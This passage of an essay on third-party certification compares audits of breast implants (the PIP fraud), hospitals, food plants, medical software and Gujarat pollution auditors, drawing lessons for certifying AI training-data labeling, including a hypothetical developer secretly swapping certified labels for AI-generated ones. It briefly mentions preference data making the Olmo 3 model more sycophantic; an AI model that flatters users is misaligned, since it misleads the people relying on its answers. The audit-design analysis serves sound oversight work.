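| Maker | Who reported | Ruptures | Share of implants sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Surgeons | 78 | 0.11% |
| PIP | Surgeons and PIP | 448 | 0.61% |
| Sebbin, a competitor | Surgeons | 32 | 0.12% |

AFSSAPS compared manufacturers using surgeons' reports of ruptures, because few manufacturers reported their own. PIP looked normal on that measure, and AFSSAPS attributed its higher overall figure to the company's unusual diligence in reporting. But surgeons had underreported, and they later told the agency about another 85 ruptures that had happened by 2009, which would have roughly doubled PIP's rate.

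One surgeon in Marseille filed 13 reports in 2008 and 2009 and asked for a chemical investigation. In November 2009, an expert who advised AFSSAPS passed on an informant's photographs of drums that did not contain Nusil gel. The agency asked PIP about its suppliers, and PIP named only Nusil. Some of the documents PIP sent did not match, so AFSSAPS arranged an inspection for 16 March 2010. It gave PIP five days' notice because it did not yet suspect fraud.

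Jean-Christophe Born, one of the two inspectors, described the visit at the criminal trial, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The first day went smoothly. On the second, the inspectors looked through the fence at another PIP site and saw containers labeled with a material they did not know. By the time they walked in through the gate, the labels were gone. They eventually found labels for Silop, an industrial silicone oil. PIP's managers said they had used it for about a thousand samples. Born's team estimated the quantity at nine tonnes, or nine kilograms per sample. Nine tonnes would fill about 30,000 implants at a typical 300 grams each. Born admitted that he might not have found the fraud without the photographs.

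AFSSAPS stopped sales on 29 March, and TÜV withdrew its last certificates on 6 April. ANSM, the agency that replaced AFSSAPS, puts the number of women affected at about 40,000 in Britain, 30,000 in France, 10,000 in Spain and 7,500 in Germany. Worldwide estimates usually range from 300,000 to 400,000. In December 2013, a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for aggravated fraud and gave four other managers lighter sentences. An appeal court upheld his sentence in 2016.

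Laboratory tests showed that the gel could irritate tissue but did not damage genes, and France's cancer institute found no increased risk of breast cancer. The implants ruptured more often than other brands, though the rupture rate ranged from zero to 10% in a survey of 11 surgeons who had used 10,924 PIP implants.

### What the certificate promised

TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

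In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They were allowed to do all three, but had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court called this a "duty to be alert". According to its press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), notified bodies work to protect patients, but national law determines when patients can claim damages from them.

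Under this rule, TÜV had no duty to read the business records until it had evidence of a problem, even though the records contained evidence of the substitution. A certifier that checked less would therefore have had fewer reasons to investigate further.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV had no evidence that required it to do more. In February 2020, the same court ruled in a health insurer's case that a negligent notified body can owe patients damages under German law. It sent that case back to a lower court to determine whether TÜV had been negligent.

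French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A lower court found it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In 2018, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, threw out the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris, Reuters reported. The Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in May 2021. In a separate case with 20,000 victims, a Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence also ruled against TÜV, in favor of more than 13,000 women. The court said TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorized supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

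In two rulings from January and June 2024, the French Court of Cassation held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have exposed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites these rulings as the French position.

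TÜV's defense is stronger than the French rulings might suggest. The company says the fraud was "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). The French regulator had missed it in 2001, and prosecutors treated TÜV as one of PIP's victims. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, an official French report concluded that even an unannounced inspection might not have uncovered such an elaborate fraud. The Court of Justice also agreed with TÜV that the law did not generally require the checks the company had left out.

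TÜV could have detected the fraud without a surprise visit by comparing how much gel PIP bought with how many implants it made. PIP might have forged its own invoices, but TÜV could have asked Nusil how much gel it had sold to PIP.

### Repairs to the system

In 2013, the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and some notified bodies began to make them. The Schmitt ruling then caused uncertainty about whether they were necessary, as Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, settles the question:

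- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, on top of or combined with their regular audits, and must keep the schedule secret.
- They must test a sample of the devices or of material from the production process.
- For devices in the highest risk class, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities match the number of finished devices.
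- As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- Experts from the Commission and other countries help national authorities assess the notified bodies themselves.

The quantity check seems the most useful against a fraud like PIP's. Product tests could also have worked, provided the auditor picked the implants. According to the French health authorities' report, AFSSAPS inspectors chose their own samples, "contrary to the practices" of notified bodies. If half of the implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them, but PIP could have supplied five good ones if it had made the selection.

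Unannounced visits are less promising on their own. If each visit has a 50% chance of exposing a fraud, a company visited twice in ten years has a 25% chance of escaping detection. The real chance is probably higher, because a trick that works on one visit is likely to work on the next. PIP's staff also needed only minutes to remove the labels.

There is little evidence on whether the reforms work. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 to roughly 50 as supervision became stricter, which suggests that the new rules drove out some of the weaker ones but doesn't show that the remaining bodies catch more fraud. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often certified manufacturers substituted materials before and after the changes, and one would be hard to make because undetected fraud would be missing from the data.

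For AI systems assessed by a notified body, Annex VII of the AI Act does not require unannounced visits or checks on quantities.

### Substituting the labels

A developer could do with labels what PIP did with gel. In a hypothetical case, it might buy 20,000 pairs of medical answers from a certified labeling company, whose pharmacists compare them carefully, and then train its model on those and another 492,000 pairs that an AI model wrote and judged. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the additional pairs would cost less than $10,000 with AI, compared with about $640,000 with human labelers.

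An auditor who visits the labeling company finds real pharmacists, accurate logs and good labels for the ibuprofen question, but the certified pairs make up only 4% of the preference data. The developer is deceiving its customers if it tells them that pharmacists labeled its training data, though it may say nothing false if it only mentions that its supplier has a certificate.

A good first check would be to compare the number of pairs used in training with the number certified. Suppose the training log shows 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 512,000 pairs. If the developer had used only the 20,000 certified pairs, it would have repeated each one more than 25 times on average. Developers usually make only a few passes over preference data, so the auditor should ask where the other pairs came from.

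Counting works less well for data than for gel, though. A developer can train any number of models on the same labels, whereas a manufacturer can use gel only once. PIP also wanted to save money, and buying enough Nusil gel to make its records add up would have wiped out the savings. A developer might instead prefer pairs built from users' clicks because they make the model more popular, and willingly buy 512,000 certified pairs without using them. Its invoices, the supplier's payroll and the training log would all match.

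The auditor therefore needs to sample the data that the training run read, not a folder the developer prepared. The labeling company can then look up each sampled pair in its records. In the example with 20,000 certified pairs, three random draws would have a better than 99.9% chance of including a pair the company had never seen. If the developer had replaced only 1% of the data, the auditor would need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of finding a replaced pair.

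The labeling company could also give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file it delivers, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would compare this fingerprint with that of the file used in training. Both methods depend on knowing which files the training run used, and a developer could keep a second set of logs, much as PIP reportedly kept a second database. Proving technically which data trained a model is harder.

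Surgeons' complaints and an informant's photographs led the inspectors to PIP's gel, which 12 favorable audits had failed to uncover. A certifier of labeling could give the engineers who train the model a confidential way to contact it, and could also read users' complaints about the model before each audit. If a user complained about the model's advice on ibuprofen, for example, the certifier would have a reason to ask which labels the model had learned it from.

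## Hospitals, food plants and medical software: good process and actual results

PIP is a single case, so it doesn't show whether organizations with approved processes generally get better results. Hospitals provide better evidence, because inspectors approve thousands of them and governments count their patients' deaths.

To receive payments from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, a hospital must either be accredited (formally approved) by a private organization or pass a review by a state agency. About three quarters choose a private organization, usually the Joint Commission, whose surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months. They look mainly at facilities, staffing and procedures, and less at whether patients recover.

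### Accredited hospitals and their patients

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. They used 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014, covering 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. They counted deaths within 30 days of admission and readmissions within 30 days of discharge, adjusting for the patients' age, sex, poverty and illnesses, and for the hospitals' size, location and type. They measured patient experience with a national survey.

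| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | under 0.001 |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Patient experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | under 0.001 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if accreditation made no difference. With four main comparisons, one is fairly likely to look significant by luck, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, to 0.0125. The difference in medical readmissions met that threshold, but the difference in medical deaths did not. Accredited hospitals did slightly worse on patient experience, and those accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

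Lam and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that there is no meaningful association between accreditation and mortality. Mortality among medical patients was 0.4 percentage points lower at accredited hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8 points. If accreditation caused the whole difference, it would save one life for every 250 medical admissions.

But accreditation may have caused none of it, because hospitals choose whether to apply. Suppose that 9% of patients die at every large hospital and 12% at every small one, and that accreditation changes nothing. If 80% of patients at accredited hospitals are in large ones, compared with 20% at other hospitals, the death rates will be 9.6% and 11.4%. Accredited hospitals would have the lower rate only because more of their patients are in large hospitals.

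The real groups differed about as much as in this example. 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. The researchers could adjust for size, but not for good management, which no database records. They expected richer and better hospitals to seek accreditation, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is. It could also look less effective than it is, if accredited hospitals attract patients who are sicker than their records indicate.

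The comparison is also limited because state agencies inspect hospitals too. Similar death rates could mean that both kinds of inspection work equally well or that neither works.

### A randomized trial

Randomization avoids the selection problem. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) describes a study in South Africa in which researchers randomly chose ten public hospitals to enter an accreditation program in 1998 and another ten to wait about two years. One of the first ten dropped out, and they removed a similar hospital from the other group.

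The program had about 6,000 standards, and its staff helped the hospitals meet them. After about two years, average compliance had risen from 38% to 76% in the first group and from 37% to 38% in the group that waited. A separate team measured eight quality indicators, including patient satisfaction, sanitation and the completeness of medical records. Only nurses' opinion of the quality of care clearly improved. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) reports a median effect of 2.4 percentage points across the indicators.

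The hospitals doubled their compliance with little sign of better care. A labeling company could probably raise its audit score without labeling data much better. But the trial is weak evidence that accreditation fails, and Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of its evidence as very low. Only one of the nine hospitals had earned accreditation by the end, and the researchers dropped death rates as an indicator because they could not compare them fairly between hospitals. The accreditor's chief executive and two co-authors blamed the disappointing results on badly timed measurements. The accreditor also scored compliance itself, so the real improvement may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

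### Before and after accreditation

In *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) used records from 2000 to 2017 to follow Mexican public hospitals over time. In one of their two analyses, deaths at health ministry hospitals rose by about 1.3 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation. Some bloodstream infections became less common, but deaths from diabetes increased. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. They cite earlier interviews suggesting that some hospitals passed accreditation by sharing equipment or staff, in which case the accreditors approved resources that patients might not find there later.

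Results from South Korea were more favorable. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that hospitals had fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after accreditation than before. Hospitals that met the criteria for patient care also had lower mortality than those that did not, which suggests that better care may explain the drop. But treatment for both conditions may have improved over the same period for other reasons.

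Infection Control Today reports that a study of 276,980 patients in Denmark found lower mortality at hospitals that met all the accreditation requirements than at those that met only some. This is evidence that patients can use accreditation results to choose a better hospital, but it doesn't show that working toward the requirements makes a hospital better.

A labeling certificate could be good evidence about a model even if the audit changed nothing, as long as careful developers were much more likely than careless ones to have one. If careless developers learned to pass the audit, the certificate would no longer be good evidence.

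Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* that patients admitted during the week of a surprise inspection were less likely to die, and that mortality then returned to its usual level. Staff can apparently provide safer care when someone is watching, but they don't keep it up. An auditor who watches labelers for a week may also see better work than the developer usually gets.

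Reviews of research on hospital accreditation reach mixed conclusions. Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, examined 76 studies, only one of them a randomized trial. Accredited hospitals tended to do better on process measures and to have shorter patient stays. Readmissions and patient satisfaction seemed unrelated to accreditation, and the results on mortality conflicted. The team's listed affiliations include Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor, but the review doesn't seem one-sided.

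Lewis and Hinchcliff (2023), in *Hospital accreditation*, reviewed 33 earlier reviews and found the effect of accreditation still contested. They also criticize the research for failing to explain how accreditation would improve care. Without such an explanation, an accreditor can't tell which of several thousand standards matter. The Joint Commission (2025) announced a redesigned program with fewer burdens on hospitals and new measures based on outcomes.

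### Hazard analysis in food plants

Food safety regulators usually have a clearer idea of how a step in production affects the result. Many of them require hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method that the food company Pillsbury developed with NASA to keep astronauts' food safe. It is a form of management-based regulation, because each plant writes its own plan. A dairy's plan might work like this:

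1. Staff list the hazards, such as *Salmonella* in raw milk.
2. They identify the critical control points, the steps at which they can remove a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. Here, that step is pasteurization.
3. They set a critical limit for the step, such as heating the milk to at least 72°C for 15 seconds.
4. They monitor the temperature and the flow of milk continuously.
5. They decide in advance how to correct a failure. If the temperature drops, a valve sends the milk back for reheating.
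6. They verify that the plan works, for instance by checking the thermometers and testing samples of the finished milk.
7. They keep records of all this for inspectors.

The critical limit comes from experiments on bacteria. At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of them in each second. If D is the time it takes to kill 90%, the number still alive after t seconds is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

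where N₀ is the number at the start. Suppose D is three seconds for a certain bacterium. After 15 seconds, one in 100,000 will be alive. If the milk spends only 12 seconds at that temperature, one in 10,000 will survive, or ten times as many. A reliable temperature record is therefore strong evidence that the milk is safe, even if nobody tests that particular bottle. Process evidence about labels has no comparable formula behind it.

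### The 1996 meat rule and Supreme Beef

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children and sickened 732 other people, according to the National Law Review. The US meat inspection agency, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), responded with new rules, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). FSIS's *Key Facts* (1996) lists their four main elements. Every meat and poultry plant needed a HACCP plan and written sanitation procedures, plants had to test for bacteria that indicate fecal contamination, and FSIS would test for *Salmonella*. Food Safety Magazine's *Salmonella* (2011) explains that the agency used its tests to verify that a plant's HACCP plan worked.

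Raw ground beef needs that check more than milk does, because grinding doesn't kill bacteria and can spread them through the meat. FSIS set a limit of 7.5% of samples positive for *Salmonella* and allowed five positives in each round of 53 samples. A plant exactly at the limit would pass a round about 80% of the time, and one with twice that rate would pass about 17% of the time. One round could therefore give the wrong result, but a plant that failed several probably had a problem.

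Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company, repeatedly failed to meet the limit. According to animallaw.info's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*, FSIS gave the company until 25 October 1999 to show that its controls were adequate or that it had come into compliance. The company promised to meet the limit within 180 days but did not explain how. FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors, without whom the plant could not legally sell its meat, and the company sued the same day.

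The company won *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001) in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court accepted that the *Salmonella* had arrived in the raw meat and did not result from unsanitary conditions in the plant. *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (CIDRAP News, 2001) reports that, under the ruling, the department could no longer close plants for exceeding the limit. FSIS could still take samples and inspect a plant's procedures.

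A labeling company could make the same argument about a model that gives dangerous advice on ibuprofen. It may be right, since the model could have learned the advice in pre-training, before any training on the labels. A developer could find out by testing the model just before and just after training on the labels, much as a grinder could test meat when it arrives and again when it leaves. An outcome test needs this kind of comparison before a certifier can hold the labeling company responsible for the result.

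The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in 2011 that infections with the type of *E. coli* behind the 1993 outbreak had fallen by almost half in about 15 years, while *Salmonella* infections had not fallen. Since 1994, the government had treated that *E. coli* in ground beef as an illegal contaminant, so it could act on a positive test. The difference fits the idea that process rules work better when regulators can also act on test results. The support is weak, though, because many *Salmonella* infections come from foods that the meat rule did not cover, such as eggs and vegetables.

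### Peanut Corporation of America

An auditor can also ignore outcome data that already exists. In March 2008, an auditor from the American Institute of Baking (AIB) visited a Georgia plant owned by Peanut Corporation of America and rated its overall food safety "superior". Within a year, investigators had traced a national *Salmonella* outbreak to the company. The CDC eventually counted 714 confirmed illnesses and linked nine deaths to the outbreak.

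*Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a New York Times article that the law firm Marler Clark republished, describes the audit. The company knew the auditor was coming and paid for the visit. He had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry *Salmonella*.

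The auditor did not test for *Salmonella*, which the audit did not require. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products but apparently never asked for the results. ABA Journal's *Suits Filed Against Peanut Corp.; FDA Says Managers Knew of Contamination* reports that about a dozen internal tests over two years had indicated contamination. After the initial positives, the company sent products to an outside laboratory, which found none.

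A negative retest is weak evidence that a batch is safe. If 5% of the samples in a contaminated batch contain *Salmonella*, a single retest will miss it 95% of the time, so the first positive result is still good evidence that the batch is dangerous. In 2015, a court sentenced the company's former president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison over the shipments.

Like AIB, state inspectors and another private auditor missed the danger. The inspectors found only minor problems, and the auditor gave the plant 91 out of 100. But *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*, a post on the food safety site barfblog, reports that Nestlé inspected the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it both times. Nestlé was a second party with its own products at stake, while Kellogg relied on AIB's ratings. In this case, independence from the buyer evidently didn't improve the certifier's judgment.

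Marler Clark also describes an audit that rated the maker of Veggie Booty, a children's snack, "excellent." The audit did not cover the company's suppliers, one of which had provided spices contaminated with *Salmonella*, and as many as 2,000 people fell ill. A labeling audit could have the same gap if the company subcontracted some of its work.

In 2011, contaminated melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a *Listeria* outbreak that killed at least 33 people. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* reports that an auditor had given the farm's packing facility a score of 96% that July. After an earlier audit, the farm asked how to make its operation safer, and the auditor advised replacing a cooler that reused its water. The farm then bought equipment previously used on potatoes. The advice addressed a real risk, but the certifier needed to check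 whether the replacement was safer.

These cases show that a plant can get a high score and still produce deadly food, but they don't show that high scores are worthless. Reporters look into audits after an outbreak, so the cases leave out highly rated plants that had no outbreak, and AIB said it inspected more than 10,000 sites in a single year. To estimate how well a "superior" rating predicts safety, someone would have to compare contamination rates at plants with high, low and no ratings.

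### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried a similar approach with software between 2017 and 2022. Developers update software far more often than manufacturers redesign a pacemaker, and the FDA wanted to avoid a full review of every update. It proposed to appraise the developer first, review its products more lightly, and then monitor how they performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. A federal paperwork law requires special approval to collect the same information from ten or more.

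FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes what the agency tried to measure. FDA staff interviewed engineers, clinical experts and managers, and collected 250 indicators and metrics in nine categories. These included complaints, defects, security, data quality and "rollbacks" (updates that a developer has to undo). At the lowest level, a company could show that it followed its written procedures. A more mature company could point to times when its indicators had led it to improve a product.

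The FDA found these indicators more informative than the procedures alone, which makes sense because complaints and defects are partly evidence of outcomes. A labeling auditor could likewise ask for cases in which a developer changed its labeling rules because of the model's mistakes, instead of asking only whether it has a policy for changing them.

The agency also had reviewers re-examine old applications, with an appraisal of the company replacing some of the usual documents. Reviewers could work with a full report or with a bare statement that the company had passed. A one-line certificate of this kind may be easy to use because it gives reviewers nothing to question. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

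The FDA concluded that the program was not practical under existing law and asked for new legislation. It could not require companies to supply the extra information, and it could test the approach only on applications for certain new types of device, so there were few products to study.

Besides its legal doubts, the agency concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also needed more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. For example, an excellent developer might make both an app that reminds people to take their pills and one that detects irregular heartbeats. The developer's tidy code and quick response to complaints are relevant to both, but only a study with patients can establish whether the second app detects irregular heartbeats.

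The pilot also did not establish that better appraisals go with safer software. The FDA's report assumes that rigorous processes produce safe software. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, which made their results too vague for regulatory decisions. In a 2020 update, the FDA said it needed more testing to understand how health benefits might appear in data from actual use. Nine companies were too few, since the correlation between appraisal scores and safety would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

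### A hazard plan for labels

In these fields, process evidence was most useful where people knew how a step affected a hazard and used regularly collected data on results to correct the process. Pasteurization meets both conditions. Hospital standards only partly meet the first, because they range from hand washing, which prevents infections in a well-understood way, to paperwork whose effect on patients is unclear.

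Suppose a labeling company wrote a HACCP plan for medical answers. One hazard is a model that wrongly reassures people about combining medicines. A pharmacist's review of every pair like the ibuprofen one could be a critical control point. The company would also need a critical limit, such as no more than 2% wrong labels, but nobody knows whether 2% is safe. The effect of wrong labels could depend on which ones are wrong, what else is in the data and what the model learned beforehand.

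A developer could roughly estimate how wrong labels affect the number of dangerous answers by training copies of a small model on medical pairs with 0%, 2%, 5% and 10% wrong labels, then comparing their answers. This is an advantage over hospitals, which can't treat the same patient twice. The results might not hold for a larger model or a different topic, though, whereas a dairy can rely on the same heating rule every day.

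Listing the hazards is harder, and a plan can only include control points for hazards someone has thought of. A dairy knows from earlier outbreaks which bacteria to worry about, but Olmo 3's developers had no obvious reason to expect that their preference data would make the model more sycophantic.

Regular outcome data is easier to get, at least for the developer, which can test its model every day and read users' complaints. The labeling company often delivers its data without learning how the model turned out, and its auditor may know even less. A certificate could require the developer to send the company the model's wrong answers about medicines, so that the company could find the related pairs and correct its rules. This would work for common mistakes, but for a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, the company might wait months for enough reports to know whether the new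 rules had helped.

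## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

PIP and Peanut Corporation of America both paid the auditors who approved them, but two scandals can't show how much this arrangement distorts audits in general. An experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid, then had other people remeasure the same pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

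### The ordinary system

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

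Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

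### Four changes

The researchers randomly placed 233 of the plants in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
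3. Engineering colleges that did not audit these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

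An auditor who falsified readings at one plant had a 20% chance of a backcheck there, and an auditor who falsified them at five plants had a 67% chance of a backcheck at one or more of them.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated this difference for each pollutant:

Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

They averaged Δ over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then averaged the two results. Because Δ can be positive or negative, random errors tend to cancel out, but consistent underreporting does not. The score therefore mainly measures bias.

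### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. In the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% exceeded it. In backchecks at the same plants, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the backchecks would have shown a similar cluster, so the auditors must have been inventing numbers.

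Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported about 84% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the backchecks. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting remained. For airborne particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed rules, so better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the improvement.

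About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants in the ordinary system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That description is a little generous, because the paper found a clear drop only in water pollution. The estimated drop also shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, because a few plants in the ordinary system were extremely dirty.

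The share of readings within the limits barely changed because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### What the package hides

Every plant in the reformed system got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid centrally and could be backchecked, and the fee nearly doubled. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors known for leniency would still win clients if backchecks were the only change, and if only their pay rose, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

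There is some evidence on individual parts of the reform, but it does not come from randomization. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began at the start of 2010, though anything else that changed for those plants at that time could have contributed. In the ordinary system, auditors seemed to become more accurate after one of their plants had a backcheck, which suggests that the prospect of another measurement matters even when the plant pays the auditor.

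The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with auditors. Its central fund used money raised for the research. According to J-PAL, when Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, it used software to choose the auditors but had the plants pay a fixed fee. The experiment did not test this arrangement, but it seems a sensible compromise, since a plant has less influence if it can neither choose its auditor nor negotiate the fee.

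India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require auditors to be assigned randomly but leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a company assigns itself, without explaining how these fit with random assignment. In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Debadityo Sinha of the think tank Vidhi Legal warns that the agency overseeing auditors could give in to pressure from industry or government if it is not independent.

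### Audits of factories that supply big brands

Labeling companies resemble the factories that make clothes and toys for multinational brands, since both supply large buyers who rarely see the work. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 such factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, looking for violations of rules on child labor, wages, working hours and safety. Its auditors reported 6.5 violations on average.

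| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained team member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, but this could be chance |

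More experienced teams also reported more violations, though the increase shrank with each extra year of experience. Graduate degrees made no clear difference, so training in auditing may matter more than general education. For labeling audits, that might mean teaching auditors to recognize pasted chatbot answers or shared accounts.

The effect of who paid was only about 8%, far smaller than the changes in Gujarat. One possible reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid may have had little say over the auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor could matter more than who pays. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

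Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, which rules out fixed differences between factories. But they did not assign auditors or payers at random, and they had no backchecks, so a team that reported more violations may have been more thorough or may have been stricter about borderline cases.

### What accreditation can and can't fix

Accreditation is the usual safeguard against lenient certifiers. An accreditation body examines a certifier's procedures and staff, observes some of its audits, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. A certifier that passes clients too easily therefore risks losing all its accredited business.

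ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The additions cover conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence and how they demonstrate it, the use of outside experts, remote audits, and follow-up visits. A mandatory annex on audit time could make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering hurried audits like the one at the peanut plant.

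The standard mainly addresses whether certifiers are competent and consistent. It applies to certificates for a company's whole AI management system, so it doesn't cover a certificate for labeling alone, like the one DEKRA gave LTS Group.

Accreditation also lets the client choose and pay the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes this income as a potential threat to impartiality, but it calls for certifiers to manage the threat rather than find other funding. Accreditation bodies, in turn, charge the certifiers they assess.

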